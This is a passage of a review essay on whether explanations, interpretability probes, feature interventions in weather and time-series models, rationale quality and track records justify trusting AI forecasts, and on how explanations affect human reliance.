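The researchers compared the probe with the confidence that the model writes in its answer, using two measures. For calibration error, they sorted the forecasts into ten groups by probability. They then averaged the gaps between each group's mean probability and its share of right answers, giving larger groups more weight. The separation score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. They also tested two general-purpose language models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without retraining them:

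| Model | Calibration error, probe | Calibration error, stated | Separation, probe | Separation, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

All three probes were better calibrated than the stated confidence. The Eternis result may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers seem to have chosen the best of 756 combinations using the same questions they tested it on. But the probe was also better calibrated on questions from two other sources. Its error was 0.064 on sports questions, against 0.089 for the stated confidence, and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera questions.

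For Eternis-Forecaster, the probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. It was only better calibrated, and that comparison is unfair because the researchers trained the probe on outcomes, so it could learn how often the model is right, but left the stated confidence uncorrected. The model is consistently overconfident. Answers with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with about 75% were right 44% of the time. Someone who knew this from past questions could replace 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%, without access to the activations. This correction wouldn't change the order of the forecasts, so the separation score would stay at about 0.758, and the calibration error might well fall to the probe's level.

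Sarfati and colleagues did make such a correction in a separate test on mathematics problems. For a version of Qwen3-8B they had trained to state its confidence accurately, the corrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, lower than the probe's 0.143. The probe was still better at separating right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. For the original Qwen3-8B, which they didn't prompt for a stated confidence, the probe beat the alternatives on both measures.

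Correcting the stated confidence can't improve the separation scores much, so these scores are better evidence that activations contain something the stated confidence leaves out. GLM-4.5-Air is the clearest forecasting example. Some of its traces mention a probability before the end, which could give the probe a clue. When the researchers removed these traces, the probe's lead was 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, they removed traces that contained a draft of the answer, and the remaining lead of 0.055 could be due to chance.

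### Does the probe reveal the reasoning?

The researchers also used a different probe, at layer 20, in their experiments with removed and false articles. This probe, which Sarfati and colleagues call a lie detector, pools activations with learned weights. For each pair of prompts, they compared the change in the probe's estimate with the change in the probability the model stated. Over 1,792 pairs, the sizes of the two changes had a rank correlation of 0.565, and the changes went in the same direction 83.6% of the time. In the 107 article removals that moved the forecast without visibly changing the trace, the directions agreed 78.5% of the time.

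That name is an overstatement, because they trained the probe to recognise right answers, not to detect whether a trace omits anything. A tester who has run both prompts can also see from the stated probabilities that the forecast changed. The probe confirms the change but doesn't identify the argument or article that caused it.

Some of the agreement may have nothing to do with the articles. If the runs without an article ended less confidently by chance, their activations would probably reflect that, and the probe would agree with the stated probability even if the article had no influence. The comparison with the written text is also uneven, because the much lower correlation for the wording of the trace (0.215) covers only the article removals, while the 0.565 also includes the false articles.

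A probe can do well even before the model has produced any reasoning. When the researchers used only activations from the prompt, which contained the instructions, the question and the articles, the separation score was already about 0.76. Since the model is far more accurate when an article contains the answer, the probe may partly be detecting easy questions. An estimate of 70% for a rate cut could then reflect the prompt's similarity to others the model got right, rather than how the model weighed inflation.

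More generally, a probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a network forecasts pump failures from temperature readings, and the factory runs hotter on weekdays. A probe could probably work out from the network's activations whether it is a weekend, even if the forecast doesn't depend on that. To test whether the forecast depends on it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the forecast changes. Sarfati and colleagues changed the prompts and removed the traces, but they did not alter the activations. Researchers who study numerical forecasters have altered them.

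### Adding a wave to a flat forecast

In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) studied MOMENT and Chronos, two pretrained time series models. They generated thousands of simple artificial series, some flat or sloping and others shaped like waves. Linear probes could distinguish these shapes using the models' activations, more easily at some layers than at others. The activations for the beginning and end of a series were enough to tell whether it was rising or falling. The researchers could not find where MOMENT distinguishes large waves from small ones, possibly because the model rescales every series before processing it.

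They then used the difference between two kinds of series to alter the forecast:

new activations = old activations + λ × (typical activations for waves − typical activations for flat series)

The typical activations are medians over many series, and λ sets the strength of the change. The researchers gave Chronos a flat series and made this change at every layer they studied and every position in the series. The forecast became a wave, as they had predicted. When they used the difference between rising and flat series instead, the forecast became a rising line, and a mixture of the two differences produced a rising wave. The method also worked on MOMENT, although the published examples show the model reconstructing a series instead of forecasting one.

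Altering the activations at a single position wasn't enough to produce the effect, and Chronos needed a λ of about 0.1, whereas 1 worked for MOMENT. Apart from a test on heartbeats, the series were artificial. The experiment shows that this direction in the activations can produce a wave, but not that Chronos uses it to forecast the daily cycle of electricity demand. One could test this by removing the direction while the model forecasts real demand and checking whether the cycle disappears.

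### Removing features from Chronos

Researchers who choose a concept in advance find only what they thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own large collection of patterns, called features. TimeSAE uses one to rebuild an input series, but researchers can also train one to rebuild a model's activations. The autoencoder then expresses each list of activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers examine when a feature is active and try to name it.

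Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained sparse autoencoders at six points in the largest version of Chronos, with 8,192 features at each point. Mishra removed 392 features one at a time, and each removal made the forecasts worse, as measured by CRPS, an error score for forecasts that give a range of possible values. *Dissecting Chronos* concludes that the model uses all 392 features.

The results for the last layer of the encoder, the part of Chronos that reads the past data, make this doubtful. In the larger of two tests on that layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by nearly the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. But as Mishra removed more and more of the 200 features together, the error hardly changed, going from 3.59 to 3.58. In a smaller test, removing 64 features together even improved the forecasts.

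The damage probably comes from the procedure. To remove a feature, Mishra replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, which is never perfect. If Mishra compared the results with the untouched model, every removal would include the same damage from imperfect reconstruction.

The results for a middle layer are more convincing. Removing one feature there raised the error by 38.61, compared with a median of 1.26, and a constant loss can't explain such a difference. Many of the features in that layer respond to sudden upward jumps, so Chronos might miss such jumps without them. Mishra measured only the overall error, so this remains untested.

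### Making a hurricane stronger

Weather is a better test, because meteorologists know a lot about what a forecast should look like. GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, forecasts the world's weather in six-hour steps and uses each forecast as input for the next. Internally, it represents the atmosphere with 512 activations at each of 40,962 mesh points, and it updates these activations in 16 layers.

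MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder with 4,096 features on the eighth layer of a weather model. One feature was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones, and it detected them with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single activation.

To test whether GraphCast uses this feature, they took the forecast for Hurricane Ida in August 2021 and changed the feature's strength at every step for ten days:

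new strength = (1 + γ) × old strength

They also added back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, which avoids the problem in the Chronos experiment. With γ between −0.5 and 0.1, the hurricane weakened or strengthened with the feature, as predicted, while keeping roughly the same path and still dying down over land. For moderate changes, the wind and pressure around the eye also stayed in the balance that physics requires. With γ at 0.5, the storm grew without limit, which no real hurricane does.

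MacMillan and Ouellette also found features that rise and fall with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. They suggest that it infers the ice from the weather, but note that they have shown only a correlation. Many things besides sea ice follow a yearly cycle, and features with daily and seasonal rhythms appeared even in an untrained GraphCast with random parameters. Nobody changed the ice features to see whether the forecast responded.

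### Two more features and seven storms

In *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, Gu and Last (2026) used the same autoencoder to study a known weakness of GraphCast. When a cyclone intensifies quickly, its central pressure drops, and GraphCast usually forecasts too small a drop. They chose one feature associated with convection (rising warm air) and one associated with vorticity (rotation) near the surface, and altered each in forecasts of seven storms.

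Reducing the features to their usual storm-free level weakened the forecast storms, as predicted. The median drop in pressure shrank by 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for convection and 3.0 hPa for vorticity. Removing comparison features changed it by less than 0.1 hPa. The comparison features are about as active as the convection feature worldwide, but inside the storms they are only about 2% as active as the group of convection features. They are therefore a weak control, because removing them was unlikely to have much effect.

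Strengthening the features generally deepened the storms, but the forecasts didn't always improve. With the best strength for each storm, chosen after seeing the result, the median error fell by 51% for convection and 42% for vorticity. A forecaster can't choose that way. When Gu and Last chose the strength for each storm from the other six, the median errors in central pressure were:

- unmodified forecast: about 6.4 hPa
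- stronger convection feature: 7.4 hPa
- stronger vorticity feature: 2.5 hPa
- simple correction for GraphCast's average error on the other six storms: 2.3 hPa

For Typhoon Haishen, tripling the convection feature's excess over its normal level raised GraphCast's error from 4.9 to 16.1 hPa. These errors are relative to ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that GraphCast learned from. ERA5 itself puts the central pressure of these storms more than 40 hPa too high.

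The vorticity result is good evidence that the storms GraphCast predicts depend on that feature. But someone who only wants a better pressure forecast could do slightly better by adding the average past error to the forecast. Similarly, someone could correct a language model's overconfidence without a probe.

A feature with no physical meaning also affected the forecast. It was active at fixed points of GraphCast's mesh, and it stayed active at those points when Gu and Last rotated the whole atmosphere to other longitudes. Removing it raised the two-day forecast error in a standard measure of upper-air pressure patterns by 19%, averaged over six starting dates. Removing the vorticity feature had little effect on this worldwide measure, though it did affect the forecast inside storms. Checking only the features with meteorological names would therefore miss part of what the forecast depends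 on.

### What a feature's name is worth

Gu and Last named each feature by comparing the weather where it was active with the weather elsewhere. They warn that this doesn't prove that a feature represents convection or vorticity. Another autoencoder might also divide the same activations into different features.

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on GraphCast's eighth layer from different random starting points and compared their features with 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. The feature that best matched the cyclones' positions had a median F1 score of 0.512 in one autoencoder and 0.345 in another, so "the cyclone feature" depends partly on the training run. In all five autoencoders, information about position, strength and pressure was spread over several features, with some overlap.

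The same researchers found that in GraphCast's deeper layers, the best-matching features fit a cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position, as one would expect if the network moves the storm forward as it computes. However, they did not alter the network's internal activity, and they say their results establish "correspondence rather than use".

De Felice and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that such matches between a model's internals and human concepts are "incidental rather than structural" because nothing in the training requires them. Unlike a concept bottleneck model, GraphCast doesn't have to compute its forecast from named concepts, and a retrained version might have no feature that a meteorologist would recognise as a cyclone.

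### How much researchers have explained, and who can try

Researchers have explained only a small part of any of these models. Using a rough automatic method, Mishra could label 17.2% of the 49,152 features in Chronos. In their storm experiments, Gu and Last altered six named features, all from one of GraphCast's 16 layers. All three GraphCast studies leave out the activations that the model computes for the 327,660 connections between mesh points. None of the studies follows a forecast through the layers from start to finish, for example from a warm patch of sea to a deeper storm.

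Even less is known about how language models forecast events. The probe for Eternis-Forecaster reads one number from the activations but doesn't show how the model produced them. Anthropic traced only part of how Claude adds 36 and 59, even though that prompt is short, and the prompts in Eternis-Forecaster's test set average about 2,900 tokens.

The research is also recent, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (2026) notes that few people have applied these methods to weather models. Results from GraphCast may not carry over to AIFS, a different AI model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run in its daily service since February 2025.

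Reading a model's internal activity requires its parameters, which are public for GraphCast, Chronos and MOMENT. Gu and Last worked entirely with published models and data. The work can still take a lot of computing. MacMillan and Ouellette's 40 years of weather data produced 2.39 billion lists of activations for each layer.

Outsiders can't read a forecast from the internal activity of many of the best language-model forecasters. Murphy's agent runs on models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose parameters Google doesn't publish, so only Google can record the activations. A company like Google could publish a probe's estimate beside each forecast, but outsiders would have to judge that estimate as they would any other probability, by comparing it with what happened.

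## Rationale quality and track record as reasons to trust a forecast

Most people who use a forecast can't record the model's activations or edit its reasoning trace. They have only the forecast, its rationale and perhaps the results of earlier forecasts. Even if the rationale doesn't explain how the model produced the forecast, it may contain good grounds for expecting the event, and a reader can check those without knowing anything about the model.

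### Checking the grounds for a forecast

Suppose a model gives a bill a 24% chance of becoming law. In its rationale, it estimates a 60% chance that the bill gets through committee, a 50% chance that it then passes the lower house, and an 80% chance that it then passes the upper house. A reader can compare these figures with what happened to similar bills. If she knows that the leaders of the lower house have just come out against the bill, she can replace the 50% with 20%, and the total falls to about 10%. The calculation helps her judge the bill's chances even if the model settled on 24% first and chose the three figures to match.

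On this view, people should judge a rationale as they would other research, by whether the sources are real, the base rates come from comparable cases and the conclusion follows. Links to original documents and small calculations are the easiest parts to check. Checking whether prose supports a particular number is harder, as with the four reasons FutureSearch gave for a 7% chance that the rate of colds would halve. FutureSearch sells forecasts with rationales, so it profits if customers accept this argument.

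Rationales also help people combine forecasts, because they can show whether the forecasters relied on the same evidence, which the probabilities alone don't reveal. Suppose two advisers both start from 50%, study the evidence and arrive at 70%. If their evidence was independent, the combined odds are (0.7 / 0.3)² = 5.4, which is a probability of 84%. If both read the same report, the combined probability is still 70%.

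Rationales take time to write and read, and some forecasts are useful without them. People plan around weather forecasts because the forecasts are usually right, and few ask how the forecaster arrived at them. Numbers alone can also show that a forecaster has suddenly changed their mind or that forecasters disagree widely, and an explanation would be worth the effort in those cases.

Another objection is that people often ask for reasons because they distrust the forecaster. Someone who suspects that a language model invented its numbers may not be reassured by its rationale, since it could have invented that too. She could check the sources, but at five minutes each, the 212 sources on colds would take almost 18 hours. It would help her to know whether forecasts with better rationales tend to be more accurate.

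### Sixty marks of a good rationale

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on human forecasts in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*. The forecasts came from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants forecast political, economic and security events and could write down their reasons. The researchers took each person's first rationale for each yes-or-no question and dropped those under ten words, which left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words.

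GPT-4o scored every rationale on sixty patterns, giving 0 if a pattern was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if it was clear. The patterns include reasoning from the statistics of past cases, citing only evidence for a favoured outcome, and treating the outcome as nearly certain. The researchers then fitted a formula that combines these scores into one quality score, and tested it on rationales they hadn't used to fit it.

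They measured the accuracy of a single forecast against the crowd, meaning the median of up to 11 earlier forecasts by other people:

accuracy = crowd's Brier score − forecaster's Brier score

If the crowd gave 60%, the forecaster gave 80% and the event happened, her accuracy is 0.16 − 0.04 = +0.12. If it didn't happen, her accuracy is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28. For the accuracy of a forecaster, they averaged her results over a season, adjusted for the difficulty of each question, and included only people with at least ten rationales. The correlations with accuracy were:

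| | Single forecasts | Forecasters over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score from the sixty patterns | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older methods of text analysis | 0.06 | 0.39 |

A correlation of 0.19 means the quality score accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy, while 0.51 corresponds to about 26%. Much of the difference comes from luck, which largely averages out over a season. One good rationale is therefore weak evidence that its forecast will be accurate, but ten good rationales from the same person are fairly strong evidence that she forecasts well.

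The score is also better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones, so an outstanding rationale is little more reason to trust a forecast than an ordinary one. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by quality score, the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 and the third-lowest by 0.04. Accuracy then rose by 0.01 from the fourth group to the sixth and by 0.02 from the seventh to the ninth.

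GPT-4o's training data probably covered the events of 2011 to 2015, so the model might have given higher marks to arguments for what happened. To test this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same formula to a newer study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, well after GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff. The correlations were 0.16 for single forecasts and 0.46 for forecasters, so knowledge of the outcomes can't explain most of the original result.

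### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of some of the rationales from 1 to 5. Across 5,190 rationales with at least three ratings, the average rating correlated with accuracy at only 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the quality score on the same rationales.

The raters seem to have given a lot of credit for length. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts. They hardly marked down extreme confidence, the strongest sign of a bad forecast. They also often disagreed, with an average correlation of 0.33 between two raters.

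The comparison favours GPT-4o somewhat, because it received both the probability and the text, while the raters saw only the text. It could therefore penalise a forecast of 99%, or an argument that didn't fit the probability given. In the newer study, human ratings did slightly better than the quality score on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16), though still worse on forecasters (0.33 against 0.46). Readers' impressions are therefore somewhat useful. But length was the best single predictor of the ratings in that study, and a language model can easily write a long rationale.

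### From human writers to language models

People wrote all the rationales in these tests, and the results may not hold for language models. People who have given a question little thought often write that they just feel it won't happen, and such rationales get low quality scores. A language model can write a fluent rationale with a base rate and a scenario for each side even when its forecast is poor, especially if it is prompted to include them. Few such rationales would fall in the lowest-scoring groups, where the score is most informative.

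A pattern may also go with accuracy in people without causing it. Good forecasters may cite base rates because they are careful, and forecast well because they are careful in other ways too. With a model, researchers can add the pattern and see what happens. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 the same 100 questions with 38 different prompts. Compared with a plain prompt, the changes in Brier score included:

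- start from how often similar events have happened: −0.011
- use Bayesian reasoning (adjust a starting probability for each piece of evidence): +0.030

Lower scores are better, so the base-rate prompt helped a little, but the gain could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of prompts they had tried. The Bayesian prompt made forecasts worse, by too much to attribute to chance even after that correction. It also moved the forecasts further from 50%, from an average distance of 13 percentage points to 20. A rationale that works through the evidence in this way would look careful but accompany a worse forecast.

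This experiment doesn't settle whether a model forecasts better when its rationales are better. To find out, someone would have to score thousands of model-written rationales, as Karvetski and colleagues did with human-written ones. Newer models may also respond differently to the same prompts.

One of the sixty patterns could be misleading when applied to forecasting systems. This pattern, that the rationale fitted the number, had the largest positive weight in the quality score, both for single forecasts and for forecasters. Averaging several runs usually makes a system's forecasts more accurate, but it breaks this fit because no run argued for the average. Also, if a developer trained a model to score well on all sixty patterns, its rationales would score higher even if its forecasts stayed the same.

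### Scoring a model's sources and events

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores a language model's evidence separately from its answer. The test has 345 resolved questions from news stories and the prediction market Polymarket. The model receives a question, a pretend date and a search tool that returns only articles from before that date. It submits an answer with a probability, its sources and, in some versions of the test, a causal graph (a diagram of dated events with arrows showing which led to which).

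For each question, AI agents that knew the outcome had collected articles, explained why things turned out as they did, and drawn a reference graph. Chi and colleagues use this material for two scores:

- source precision: the share of the model's sources that are also in the reference collection
- key-event recall: the share of the five most important reference events that appear in the model's graph, with similar wording and a date within seven days

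A model that cites eight articles, five of them in the reference collection, has a source precision of 62.5%.

The main comparison used six models and 120 of the questions. To keep out remembered outcomes, the researchers dropped a question for any model whose knowledge cutoff came after the question had opened. This left 525 pairs of a model and a question, and it made a large difference for GPT-5.4, whose accuracy without search fell from 69.2% on all 120 questions to 52.7% on the 55 that remained. The average results were:

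| | Correct answers (%) | Source precision (%) | Key-event recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 58.7 | – | – |
| Causal graph, no search | 56.6 | – | 4.9 |
| Search | 68.8 | 62.9 | – |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4 | 58.5 | 9.8 |

Search improved the accuracy of all six models, but they were all less accurate with search and a graph than with search alone. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 58.2% when it also had to draw a graph, but its Brier score hardly changed (0.181 and 0.182), so the model may have been nearly undecided on some of the questions it went on to get wrong. Still, a user who asks for a more elaborate explanation shouldn't expect a better forecast.

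The results for sources look more encouraging. When the models searched and drew a graph, source precision was 62.6% for correct forecasts and 48.0% for wrong ones. With search alone, the gap was much smaller (63.7% against 61.5%). For one of the six models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrong forecasts made with a graph had higher source precision than correct ones (60.0% against 56.4%).

The way the agents chose the reference articles could also produce part of the gap. Suppose the question is whether a strike will end by June, and the strike does end by then. Agents looking for the causes will collect articles about progress in the talks. A model that predicted a deal will have cited more of those articles than one that predicted the strike would go on, even if both interpreted the evidence equally well. A reader also can't compute this score until the outcome is known, and she needs to decide whether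 to trust the forecast before then.

The reference graphs contain many errors. Human annotators reviewed 492 of the events and accepted 336 of them (68.3%). They rejected 113 for factual errors: in 60 cases the cited article didn't support the event, in 27 the date was wrong, and in 26 they couldn't confirm that the event had happened as described. They left the other 43 undecided. They didn't check every causal arrow or every importance estimate used to choose the five key events.

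The low key-event recall of 9.8% is a rough figure. More lenient matching of the wording raises it to 14.2%, and some of the five events may have happened after the pretend date, so a model could only have guessed them. The models also submit a written rationale, but none of the three scores measures the quality of its argument.

### Relying on the record alone

In the tournament, forecasters' past results predicted their later accuracy better than the quality of their rationales did. Among people who took part in consecutive seasons, accuracy in one season had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the quality score. The quality score is therefore most useful for a forecaster who has no record yet.

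If a record is good enough, perhaps nobody needs the explanation. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, make a version of this argument for computer simulations. They call a process opaque to a person if she can't access and check all the steps that justify its result. Large computations have far too many steps for any human to check, so if knowledge required checking them, nobody could know anything from a simulation. Durán and Formanek reply that people can justifiably believe the result of a reliable process, and that the evidence for its reliability can come from outside the computation. They name four sources of such evidence:

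- verification and validation, which test whether the program calculates correctly and whether its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive reasonable changes to the assumptions
- the history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge

They expect much of this to apply to other uses of computers, given suitable methods. But a learned forecaster has less of this support than a typical simulation. Engineers simulate a bridge using physics that other experts can assess, whereas nobody wrote down the rules a language model uses to forecast interest rates. The case for relying on the language model therefore depends more on its track record.

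Doctors sometimes rely on a treatment's results without knowing why it works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. A convincing explanation, meanwhile, can be wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from a breast with cancer, because in theory this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

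A track record is a reason to trust a new forecast only if that forecast resembles the ones in the record. For some of the forecasts people care about most, a relevant record is hard or impossible to get.

### Rare events

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a model puts it at 0.1%. A company that relied on the model would buy far too little insurance. But the average Brier score would hardly register the mistake, because the expected cost of returning q when the true chance is p is

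(p − q)² = (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00008

Counting accidents is also slow. If each plant's true chance of an accident is 1% a year, there is a 37% chance that a hundred plants will get through a year without one, and the model would then look very good. A 1% chance would become implausible only after about 300 plant-years without an accident (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05). An insurer might have that much data for chemical plants, but nobody has 300 comparable cases of a global financial crisis.

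A rationale at least gives the company something to dispute. If the 0.1% comes from one accident in a thousand plant-years, an engineer can ask whether those plants were newer or handled safer chemicals. But there is no good evidence that better rationales accompany better forecasts at such low probabilities. The tournament study also uses Brier scores to measure accuracy, and these would barely differ between forecasts of 0.1% and 1%.

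### Distant dates

The forecast about colds won't resolve until 2040, and FutureSearch will probably have replaced its system many times by then. Buyers can see results only for shorter-term questions, and accuracy depends strongly on how far ahead a forecast is made. Chi and colleagues tested three models with search and graphs at different simulated dates. The models were right about 62% to 65% of the time early in a question's life and about 77% to 80% on the day before it resolved. A track record that mixes early and late forecasts, or omits their dates, could make a system look much better at long-range forecasting than it is.

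Testing a model on questions from 2012 about 2026 wouldn't solve this, because its training data would include most of what happened in between. Checking the rationale helps a little, since a reader can look up how long trials of a nasal spray usually take and whether any have started. But the questions in the tournament stayed open for only weeks or months, so the link between good rationales and accurate forecasts is untested for forecasts made 14 years ahead.

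A forecaster can let readers check a forecast's reasoning sooner by stating what should happen along the way. If the 7% forecast depends on no spray reaching large trials before 2030, readers can check that claim ten years before the main question resolves. If the claim held, that wouldn't prove 7% was right, but if it failed, readers would have a reason to ask for a new forecast.

### Changed conditions

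Even a long and relevant track record can stop applying. A neural network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was correct because hospitals usually sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. But if a hospital had used the predictions to decide who could go home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that lowered their risk.

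Someone who defends relying on the record can correctly answer that it covered only patients who received the usual care, so this hospital would be using the network for an untested job. But the hospital has to notice that difference, and a table of past scores wouldn't show it. A doctor who saw in the explanation that asthma lowered the estimated risk would be surprised and might ask why, though she would need to know how hospitals treat asthma to find the answer.

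Without an explanation, users find out about a change from the errors that follow it. Suppose a central bank adopts a new policy, and events to which a model gives 70% now happen only half the time. If the model were still calibrated, about 14 of its next 20 such forecasts would come true, and there would be only a 5% chance of 10 or fewer. A count of 10 or fewer would therefore suggest that the model is no longer calibrated, but the count would still be above 10 about four times in ten. Making 20 such forecasts takes three weeks for a model that makes one a day about electricity demand, but two and a half years for a model that makes one for each of a central bank's eight meetings a year.

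A rationale can give an earlier warning. If the rationale is that the bank has always cut rates once inflation fell below 3%, a reader will know on the day of the announcement that this argument no longer holds. To find out whether the 70% depended on it, she would still have to add the new policy to the prompt and run the model again.

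## How explanations affect the people who use or contest a forecast

A rationale can help readers spot a wrong forecast, but only if they notice the warning signs in it. To find out whether explanations help, researchers count how often people accept a model's answer when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. A useful explanation makes people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. An explanation that people like or trust can still lead them to make worse decisions.

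### Right and wrong answers with the same polish

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil (it doesn't). Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had known the answers. Participants saw an answer from "Theta", an invented language model whose mistakes the researchers controlled. Some answers came alone, and others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. The percentages of Theta's answers that participants accepted were:

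| Shown with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |

An explanation alone raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often the model is right. If r is the share of right answers, the explanation changes the participants' own accuracy by

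11.0 × r − 4.6 × (1 − r)

percentage points, which is positive once r exceeds about 30%. If people responded in the same way to a more accurate model, its explanations would improve their answers on average while making its remaining mistakes harder to catch. The average gain is little comfort when the rare mistake is the expensive one.

Acceptance can rise in both cases because ChatGPT wrote about equally convincing explanations for right and wrong answers. The researchers asked it for a paragraph on why the right answer was correct, and then for one on why the wrong answer was correct. Participants rated how well the paragraphs justified the answers at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so a reader who goes by the quality of the argument can't tell them apart. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that many people don't study an explanation closely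 and treat its fluency or mere presence as a sign of expertise.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used problems that readers could follow but seldom solve. They recruited high school graduates, 25 for each of five formats, to judge answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. The percentages accepted were:

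| Shown with the answer | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support this only weakly for one-sided arguments and not for reasoning traces, which raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be due to chance.

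Participants said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, the highest share for any explanation, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But DeepSeek V3 wrote the arguments after a different model, DeepSeek R1, had produced the answers.

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% of them correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers that came with unhelpful traces were wrong, so suspicious readers were more often right, and the higher accuracy doesn't mean that bad traces are good for people. But a high helpfulness rating didn't mean that a reader had checked the answer well. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly reports that people's trust in a chain of reasoning mainly followed their agreement with its conclusion,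 even when the reasoning contained errors.

### Invented reasons for real forecasts

Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006), in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (a decision support system), asked 116 business students to review forecasts for 30 series of share prices. Each forecast had a predicted price, a 95% interval and a written explanation, and students could change the price, the interval or both. The explanations varied in length and in how certain they sounded. Every student received explanations, so the experiment can't show what happens without them. The researchers cite an earlier study in which adding explanations made people accept more forecasts.

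The explanations were fictional, because the researchers had generated the series artificially and forecast them with exponential smoothing, which uses only past values. One explanation attributed a rise to a new government subsidy and predicted a fall because the rise had been excessive. Students still found the explanations slightly helpful on average.

Neither the length of the explanations nor confident wording had a consistent effect. Students changed between 41% and 45% of the predicted prices, whichever version they read. Students who read explanations that were both long and confident made smaller changes to the intervals, averaging 13.7% of the width, compared with 15.9% to 16.9% in the other groups.

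One class of 47 students also rated each explanation. They changed 54.8% of the predicted prices when they considered the explanation misleading and 26.9% when they considered it helpful. Their final forecasts had an average error of 26.6% in the first case and 16.0% in the second. Gönül and colleagues conclude that an explanation persuades people if they find it informative. But students who already agreed with a forecast may have rated its explanation more favorably for that reason. Accepting more forecasts also improves accuracy only if the forecasts are good. Exponential smoothing suits the series in this study, which were simple trends with random variation, but an equally convincing explanation could accompany a bad forecast.

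### Seeing the formula and missing the mistake

A readable model's formula is its explanation, so no separate one has to be invented. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing the formula helps. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, and the researchers chose typical apartments for which both versions predicted the same price.

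In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. Most participants would have done better on typical apartments if they had followed the model completely.

The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 to its price estimate for the two extra bathrooms, which was far too much. People who saw the model's formula corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box, even though the formula showed where the mistake came from. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

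In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. This allowed the researchers to measure how far the model moved each person:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

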